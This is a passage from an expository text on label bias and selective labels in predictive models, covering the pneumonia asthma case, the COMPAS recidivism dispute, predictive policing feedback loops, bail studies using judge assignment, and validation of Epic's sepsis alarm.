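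The 3% forecast is correct under current care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) points out that an insurer could use it to set prices. But the target for the admission decision is the risk at home. In the notation used earlier, the label bias b(X) is −12 percentage points for patients with asthma and −3 for the others.

A calibration plot would have looked sound, because about 3% of new patients with asthma would also die in hospital. Using the asthma pattern would even raise the AUROC, since the pattern helps predict who dies under current care. External validation would have revealed the problem only at a hospital that treated these patients differently. There was no data on how the admitted patients would have fared at home, just as courts have no data on how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released. Cooper and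 his colleagues considered a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but judged it unethical because some severely ill patients would have been sent home.

### How the team found the fault

One of the eight methods was a rule learner, which produces short, readable rules. One rule rated patients as low risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Caruana recalls that one night the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it at their next meeting.

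The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They said that hospitals treat asthma patients as high risk, and that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. These explanations are plausible but came from clinical experience, not measurements of how quickly or intensively hospitals had treated these patients. Intensive care may not be the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a later study of severe sepsis, found lower mortality with stable asthma even though all the patients were in intensive care (21.6% against 34.4%).

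The team inferred, but never directly showed, that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They reasoned that a more flexible model would have found anything the rule learner found. They could have tried to repair the network by removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried more that it might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. So they proceeded only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

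### Reading and editing an additive model

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and g converts the predicted probability p into log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one variable, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of variables, such as age and cancer. The model had 46 single-variable terms and ten pairs. A doctor can inspect each one as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not require giving up accuracy.

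The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation. The chest pain result may have another explanation, because the 1997 study appears to list the same variable as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If so, the variable is weak evidence of whether a patient was already under a doctor's care.

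An expert can edit a term by setting it to zero or redrawing its graph. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to log odds of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. An asthma term of −0.5 (an invented value) lowers the predicted risk to 6%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 10%, and changing the term to +0.5 raises the risk to 15%.

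The hospital records cannot show which of these values is right for a patient treated at home. Deleting the term means assuming that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors would reject. Any positive value must come from clinical judgement or outside data, as the diagnosis thresholds did in the diabetes model. The edited model will tend to score worse on held-out hospital records, because those records still reflect the effect of treatment.

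### What the error bars measured

The researchers trained the additive model with 100 rounds of bagging and drew error bars of one standard deviation on either side of each curve. The error bars were useful where data were scarce. For example, the curve for age fell after 100, which implied that a patient of 105 was at lower risk than one of 95. But the error bars were large from age 90 upwards and were consistent with no fall, so a reader had good reason to distrust the fall.

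The error bars could not reveal the problem with asthma, because no resample of the hospital records shows how an admitted patient would have fared at home. They show how much the estimated risk under hospital care depends on which patients happened to be in the data.

If the records had included very few people with asthma, the error bar might have been wide enough to make a doctor cautious. More records would have narrowed it and removed that reason for caution, just as extra readings narrowed the thermometer's interval around the wrong temperature. With 100,000 asthma patients and the invented death rate of 3%, a 95% interval runs from 2.9% to 3.1%, far below the 15% who would die at home.

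Other ensembles would have had the same weakness. The 2005 network was an average of ten networks, each trained on a random three quarters of the same training patients. Comparing different kinds of model would not have helped either, because the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model all associated asthma with lower risk. A hospital could easily have taken their agreement as evidence that the association was safe to rely on.

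### What a reader can miss

Doctors reviewing a model are most likely to spot an error when a pattern contradicts what they know. The asthma rule stood out because it had the wrong sign, but treatment can also weaken a risk factor's apparent effect without reversing it. Suppose heart failure triples the risk of death for patients at home but multiplies it by only 1.5 for those who receive good hospital care. The graph would still show that heart failure is dangerous, as doctors expect, and few would question the size of the effect.

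In the additive model, the risk of death jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and his co-authors suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump could also be an artefact. A reader can notice and question these jumps, but explaining them requires other data.

Doctors' decisions can affect a model's inputs as well as the outcomes. The database used zero for blood urea, a measure of kidney function, when the test result was either normal or missing. The model gave patients with a zero a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. If a hospital began testing everyone, this signal would change even if the patients' health stayed the same. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that, before deploying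 a model, hospitals examine how care generated both its inputs and its outcomes.

Removing a suspicious variable before training can make the problem harder to find. In a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana advised developers to keep such variables, inspect what the model learns, and edit it afterwards, because a model trained without them may reproduce their effect through correlated variables. The pneumonia data are an extreme example, since a deleted asthma column could be recovered exactly. The 1997 study lists ten diseases, including asthma, and a variable that counts how many of them each patient has. Subtracting the other nine diseases from the count gives the asthma value, and an additive model can represent the same subtraction.

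Editing after training is safer but can also be incomplete. Because the count includes asthma, the model can divide the effect of asthma between the asthma term and the count term in many ways without changing its predictions. An expert who corrects only the asthma graph may leave part of the effect in the count graph.

### Evidence from patients treated at home

The 2005 dataset was better because it included people whom doctors had treated at home. Among the 686 test patients, the network recommended home treatment for 394, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that following the network's recommendations could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States with no apparent loss of quality.

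But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues had to assume that they would have done equally well at home. The paper's figures imply that three of these 132 had a dire outcome (2.3%), compared with two of the 262 who were at home (0.8%). These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but three of the five dire outcomes in the recommended group occurred among patients for whom there was no evidence of how they would have done at home.

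### Predictions that change outcomes

Once a hospital uses a model, the predictions can change outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. A high predicted risk of readmission may prompt extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital, which makes the prediction look wrong. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

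*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose a treatment that would have helped them, and they die sooner, so the model separates the two groups better than before.

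With the pneumonia model, by contrast, harm would appear as a fall in AUROC in the paper's simplified setting. That setting has a single yes-or-no feature, and everyone receives treatment before deployment, but only patients rated as high risk receive it afterwards. With the invented figures above and two groups of equal size, AUROC would fall from 0.57 to 0.36. A new calibration plot would also show that 15% of patients rated at 3% risk were dying. Monitoring would therefore have revealed the harm, but only after patients had died, and only if the hospital tracked deaths at home. The database used to train the model covered only hospital patients.

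A model's AUROC can fall because the model is helping patients. If it directs an effective new treatment to high-risk patients, more of them survive and its predictions look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed outcomes, so it was no use for treatment decisions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work in which models deteriorated after developers retrained them on outcomes that the models' predictions had influenced.

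A hospital can learn more by measuring how the decision to admit affects patients. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) discusses comparing patients just above and just below a treatment threshold. If the threshold strictly determines who gets treatment, the comparison can be nearly as reliable as a randomised trial. For pneumonia, it would compare patients sent home because their predicted risk was just below the threshold with similar patients admitted because theirs was just above it. It would reveal little about patients far below the threshold, where a model might place a young asthma patient with no other illness.

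The 1997 study proposed randomising doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model. This avoids assigning patients to home treatment by chance, because doctors can still overrule the prediction. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Such an average result is reassuring about the policy overall, but it could conceal harm to a small group, such as people with asthma, unless the researchers report that group's outcomes separately.

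## Recidivism and bail scores trained on arrests and on released defendants

Many American courts use risk scores to estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica tested one of the most widely used scores, COMPAS, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among people with no new arrest within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received medium or high risk scores, compared with 23% of White defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high score was equally predictive for both groups. Both claims were broadly correct. An imperfect score cannot pass both sides' tests when the groups have different arrest rates.

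The dispute left two problems with the data unresolved. Arrests are only a proxy for reoffending, since police leave many crimes unsolved. The records also contain no outcomes for defendants whom judges detained.

### The audit in Broward County

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, relies on a questionnaire that most Broward defendants answer when they enter jail. According to the *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (formerly Northpointe), most of the 137 items that critics have described as inputs to the model concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

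ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong dates caused false matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. The reporters counted a person as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The main comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of records.

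| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those with a medium or high score (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

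The false matches are too few to explain gaps of about 20 percentage points. Some critics objected that ProPublica had treated medium scores as high risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, repeated the comparison at other cut-offs and still found large gaps, including at the critics' preferred cut-off of 7.

Northpointe based its defence on the last row of the table, which shows that similar shares of Black and White defendants above the cut-off had a new arrest. This property is called predictive parity. Other researchers found that COMPAS was well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar arrest rates. Chouldechova confirmed both results on the Broward data but called the calibration approximate.

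COMPAS was not very accurate for either group. In ProPublica's test, which resembles AUROC but allows for differences in follow-up time, the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 62.5% of the time for White defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Of all the people rated medium or high, 39% had no new arrest, so a probability next to each score would have given judges good reason to be cautious about individuals. But judges could not have used that probability to determine whether arrests were a fair measure of crime.

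### Why both claims can be true

Suppose a share p of some group has a new arrest. If the false negative rate is FNR, the score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. If the false positive rate is FPR, it wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do have a new arrest:

PPV = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

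FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ unless the score never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with arrest rates of 50% and 30%. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest and the score flags 300 of them. Since these make up 60% of everyone flagged, the score also flags 200 of the 500 people who have no new arrest, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people have a new arrest and the score flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 others. The false positive rate is 17%, although flagged people are equally likely to have a new arrest in both groups.

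So ProPublica's unequal error rates do not by themselves show that COMPAS misjudged anyone's chance of arrest. Any imperfect score with predictive parity would produce unequal error rates when the arrest rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Black defendants with no new arrest still had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk rating compared with White defendants with no new arrest, down from 2.6 times without the adjustment. This remaining gap would also be expected if arrest rates differ between otherwise similar Black and White defendants.

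The gap still matters because, if judges set harsher terms for everyone with a high score, Black defendants who would not have reoffended will get those terms more often than their White counterparts. A court could reduce the gap, but Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the White one, with both groups at the White PPV of 59%, would raise the Black false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. She thought it might be better in some cases to give up predictive parity, for example by using different cut-offs for the two groups. A statistical test cannot settle that choice, because it depends on how a court weighs different kinds of mistakes.

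### When arrests stand in for offences

Every quantity in the identity comes from arrest records. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which comparison to make, but both used the same recorded label. A score that is well calibrated against arrests can still be badly calibrated against crime.

Chouldechova raises this problem at the end of her paper, citing FBI figures that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. The share of offenders caught may be higher, because someone who commits several crimes has several chances of being caught. Even so, some of the Broward defendants with no new arrest probably did reoffend. If police catch Black and White offenders at different rates, comparisons of the two groups based on arrests will be misleading.

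A sensitivity analysis shows how much police catch rates would have to differ to produce the whole racial gap in recorded reoffending. If every new arrest reflects a real offence and police catch 80% of the Black defendants who reoffend, their recorded rate of 51% implies a true rate of 64%. White defendants would have the same true rate if police caught 61% of those who reoffended. If the catch rates did not vary with the score, a calibration plot drawn from arrests would look perfect, even though half of the Black defendants and 65% of the White defendants with a 40% chance of arrest would go on to reoffend.

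The Broward records would look the same if police caught both groups equally often and the true rates differed. As in the diabetes example, no interval or ensemble built from those records could show which possibility is true. The 95% interval for the Black arrest rate extends only about 1.6 points either side of 51.4%.

Evidence that policing is uneven has to come from other measurements. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones. The number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even where drivers sped equally often. The paper also cites research in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Police had concentrated in certain areas, and Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested for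 it than White people who did the same. Both studies concern offences that police find largely by looking for them, so they are weaker evidence about crimes such as robbery, which victims often report.

### How an extra variable can make a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that giving a model more data can make it worse when the recorded label is biased, though developers usually assume that more data can only help. For example, two people might each have two past arrests, but one lives where police catch half of all offences and the other where they catch a fifth. The first has probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. If past behaviour predicts future behaviour, the first person is less likely to reoffend, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes the neighbourhood will predict arrests more accurately, but may wrongly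 rank the first person as more likely to reoffend.

In the notation used earlier, where Y* is the target and Y is the recorded label, the paper's simplest rule is to leave out a variable Z if

Cov(Y*, Z | X) and Cov(Y, Z | X) have opposite signs

where Cov is the covariance and X stands for the other inputs. The rule applies when the model's prediction is linear in Z. If the label differs from the target only by independent noise, the usual advice holds and more information helps.

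The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model predicted new arrests from age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded true offending, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without the district had the higher AUROC for offending when they assumed that, among people of the same age and with the same record, those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend. The model with the district had the higher AUROC when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

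The test shows that a developer cannot tell from held-out arrests which model is better. A developer who relied on them would always be inclined to add the district, because the more accurate predictions of arrest would look like an improvement. The offending is simulated, so the test does not show which model is better in that county.

### When predictions feed the crime records

Arrest records become harder to interpret when police use predictions to decide where to patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crimes in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use independently of police records by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests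 in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

They then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. Its model, adapted from the study of earthquake aftershocks, temporarily raises predicted risk after each recorded crime. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. PredPol has defended its product by saying that it does not use race (The Markup, 2021), but in this simulation the locations of recorded crimes were enough to produce the disparity.

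Lum and Isaac also tested what happens if patrols find more crime wherever they go. They added 20% to the recorded crimes in each targeted area and fed the new total back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas kept rising relative to the rate elsewhere. An uncertainty interval around those predictions would probably have been reassuring, because the extra records would have made the targeted areas look more dangerous and better measured.

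The 20% was an assumption, so the experiment shows how feedback could work but not how strong it is in practice. The study also didn't use any of the forecasts that PredPol gave to police. Lum answers several other objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). PredPol said it did not predict drug crime, and Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drugs because they could compare police data with health surveys. Another objection is that people don't always use drugs at home. She answers that most use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. Critics also pointed out that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests. Lum says that the Oakland data included both, and that reports can be biased too if some communities call the police less often.

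The strength of the feedback depends on who finds the crimes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball and sends the only patrol to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. If the areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of patrols sent to the red area eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

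Even when crime rates differ only slightly, at 10% and 11%, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate. Choosing the area at random each day would avoid this and reveal the true rates, because past discoveries of crime would no longer affect where officers looked.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback, since they arrive whether or not a patrol is present. Suppose two areas have crime rates of 20% and 10%, so that the first should receive 67% of patrols. The paper's formula gives it 73% if patrol findings and residents' reports have equal weight in the data, and 91% if patrol findings have 90% of the weight. The feedback is therefore a much bigger concern for drug possession than for burglary. The calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, which Lum had good reason to doubt.

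### The outcomes of detained defendants

Even if every crime were recorded, the problem of selective labels would remain. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes a pretrial scale that Northpointe developed from data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been released, most under supervision. If supervision prevented some offences, the scale would also underestimate the risk of releasing similar people without supervision, just as intensive care made asthma look safe.

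Judges' release decisions can bias a risk score in the opposite direction from biased policing. Suppose judges are stricter with Black defendants and release only those who seem especially safe. The released Black defendants will then be safer than a typical group with the same recorded characteristics, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk for Black defendants in general. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods would lead the model to overestimate it. The two errors may partly cancel, but a developer cannot tell from the recorded outcomes alone.

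An ensemble might give some warning if judges detained nearly everyone of a recorded type, such as people with many missed court dates, but not if they reacted to something the database didn't record. Lenders have a similar problem with rejected applicants. A tax authority can collect the missing data by auditing people at random, but a court could hardly release defendants at random.

Some courts come close to one by accident, because they assign cases to judges by rota and some judges are more lenient than others. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to compare an algorithm with judges in New York City. Suppose that, out of every 100 similar defendants, lenient judges release 90 and strict judges release 80 (these numbers are invented). The researchers can take the 90 released by the lenient judges, remove the ten whom the algorithm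 rates as riskiest, and count the offences among the remaining 80, whose outcomes are all known because they were released. If those 80 committed fewer offences than the 80 released by the strict judges, the algorithm made better choices about whom to detain.

The comparison cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges detained. In a simulation that also needed assumptions about those people, the researchers estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more defendants.

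### Estimating what a judge who released everyone would see

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the same variation between judges to estimate the missing outcomes themselves. Suppose one judge releases 60% of defendants, of whom 20% go on to miss court or have a new arrest. A second judge hears similar cases and releases 80%, of whom 25% do so. Extending the line through these two points suggests that a judge who released everyone would see a rate of 30%. The people whom the second judge detained must then have an average risk of 50%, because

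(30 − 0.8 × 25) / 0.2 = 50

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applied the method to a model trained on released defendants, without race as an input. The analysis covered 595,186 real cases heard by 268 New York judges between 2008 and 2013. For each judge, the researchers calculated the release rate and the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among released defendants. They did this separately for Black and White defendants, then fitted curves through the judges' results and extended them to a release rate of 100%.

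The estimated risk was 34.6% for White defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants, a gap of 9 percentage points. Among released defendants, the unadjusted gap was 6.6 points. The smaller gap among released defendants is consistent with judges releasing only the safer Black defendants, but it does not prove that this is the cause.

The method requires that judges see comparable defendants. New York assigned judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, and when the researchers compared cases from the same court and time, they found little relation between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics. The method also requires that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. Because no judge released everyone, the researchers had to extend the curve beyond the most lenient judges, and the answer depends on its shape there. They tried straight lines, quadratic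 curves and a more flexible method, and got similar results. They did not have to assume that lenient judges would release everyone whom strict judges would release, which many studies of this kind must assume and which often seems doubtful.

To audit the model, the researchers set its cut-off so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the actual rate in the city. Among people with the same potential for misconduct, its release rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for White defendants than for Black defendants. An audit that used only released defendants would have put the gap 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore distorted this measure only slightly, perhaps because New York released most defendants. The distortion could be larger in a court that detained more people.

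Arnold and colleagues call the 7.9 points discrimination, but they measure it as a weighted average of gaps in error rates, which is closer to ProPublica's test than to Northpointe's. Chouldechova's identity implies that even an accurate score can fail such a test when risk differs between groups. Their definition of discrimination deliberately includes those cases. By a measure closer to Northpointe's, the disparity ran the other way, since Black defendants tended to have more misconduct than White defendants with the same recommendation. The judge-assignment method recovers missing outcomes, but those outcomes don't settle which comparison a court should care about. They also reflect any bias in arrests, because even a judge who released everyone would learn about new crimes mostly from the police.

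### Recent evidence on use and validation

The same approach can also improve a model. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, removed the differences in inputs between Black and White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In the New York data, the new algorithms eliminated discrimination as the paper defines it. Despite the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, they also predicted misconduct more accurately, because the researchers had corrected for the missing outcomes. However, the study still counts arrests as misconduct.

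The case for using scores rests partly on how often judges make mistakes. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. In their earlier paper, Arnold and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the gap between White and Black release rates to judges treating defendants with the same risk differently. A biased score could still be better than some judges, particularly if those judges rely on the same arrest records.

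It is less clear how much scores change decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that the tools have had a modest effect, or none, on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright (2024) found a larger effect in a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. She argues that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if a released defendant later commits a violent crime. The two findings are compatible if most cases are not borderline, and they suggest that an average effect can hide a strong influence on borderline cases.

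A 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, cited by ProPublica, found that most had been validated in only one or two US studies, often by the tools' own developers. Researchers still need to study how well the instruments perform, according to the 2026 review. Another comparison of scores with arrests among released defendants would add little. A study that used judge assignment to estimate the missing outcomes would be more informative, especially if it also measured offending through surveys, although few surveys can link crimes to individual defendants.

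## The Epic sepsis alarm and the difference between vendor and hospital tests

Hospitals can usually tell within days whether an inpatient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, whereas courts cannot observe the missing outcomes of detained defendants. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model designed to warn of sepsis early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but when University of Michigan researchers tested the model on their own patients in 2021, they found an AUROC of only 0.63. Part of the gap arose because the patients were different, and the rest came from how Epic had defined sepsis and from counting predictions made after doctors had already acted.

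### The model and its reported accuracy

The first Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights on the risk factors small so that the model doesn't fit quirks of its training data. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medications and procedures. Epic developed and validated it on about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model updates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes during a hospital stay, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

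The range of 0.76 to 0.83 was itself an uncertainty estimate. Epic gave it as a 95% confidence interval from three sites, without a point estimate, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Such an interval can reflect variation in the AUROC among patients and, to some extent, among the three sites. It does not account for a different definition of sepsis, and three sites are too few to represent hundreds reliably.

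### The test in Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan's academic medical centre in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have missed 82%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

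An alarm is most useful for patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic replied that the researchers had "picked a low threshold value" suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for attending physicians and nurses. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases. The researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it.

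Singh, rather than Epic, attributed the disagreement to definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic later changed its definition of onset to a more widely accepted one, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

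### Sepsis as recorded on the bill

Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. They were a convenient administrative proxy for a medical condition, like medical spending in the care-management score.

Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh pointed out that the model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. If doctors missed a case and nobody billed for it, the data recorded the patient as not having sepsis, and a high score would have counted as a false alarm.

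Testing the model at another hospital would not necessarily have revealed this problem, because an external validation can support a vendor's claim when it uses a label similar to the vendor's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier hospital study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. That study covered different patients from Michigan's, so the label may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

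### Predictions that follow the doctor

The model's use of medical orders as inputs created another problem, which researchers call label leakage. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the antibiotic order then raises the patient's score. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis two hours later, an evaluation that counts every score before that moment will credit the model with an early warning, even though the doctor acted first.

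Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect across 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They looked for orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during severe illness.

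| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers considered each type of order separately, the AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, for scores from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. Doctors often order a culture because they already suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

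The fall could also have happened because records contain less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on file when the first sepsis-related order arrived, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and his co-authors built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Although this model could not copy the doctors' orders, its AUROC still fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Leakage probably explains part of Epic's loss, but the difficulty of predicting sepsis so early may explain more of it.

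Late alerts were also common in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model alerted staff to 2,253 of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun.

### Differences between hospitals

The first model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals, even when researchers tested it the same way at each one. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

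Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two Michigan studies and obtained an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The Michigan studies cover the same hospital over overlapping periods, so the eleven results are not fully independent, but all of them were below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's interval. Michigan's 2021 interval was narrow, 0.62 to 0.64, because the study included so many patients, but its AUROC still poorly predicted the AUROC at other hospitals.

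Some models keep their accuracy when used at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke University's health system at another organisation's emergency departments. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Medical imaging models can also pick up information about the care process instead of the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

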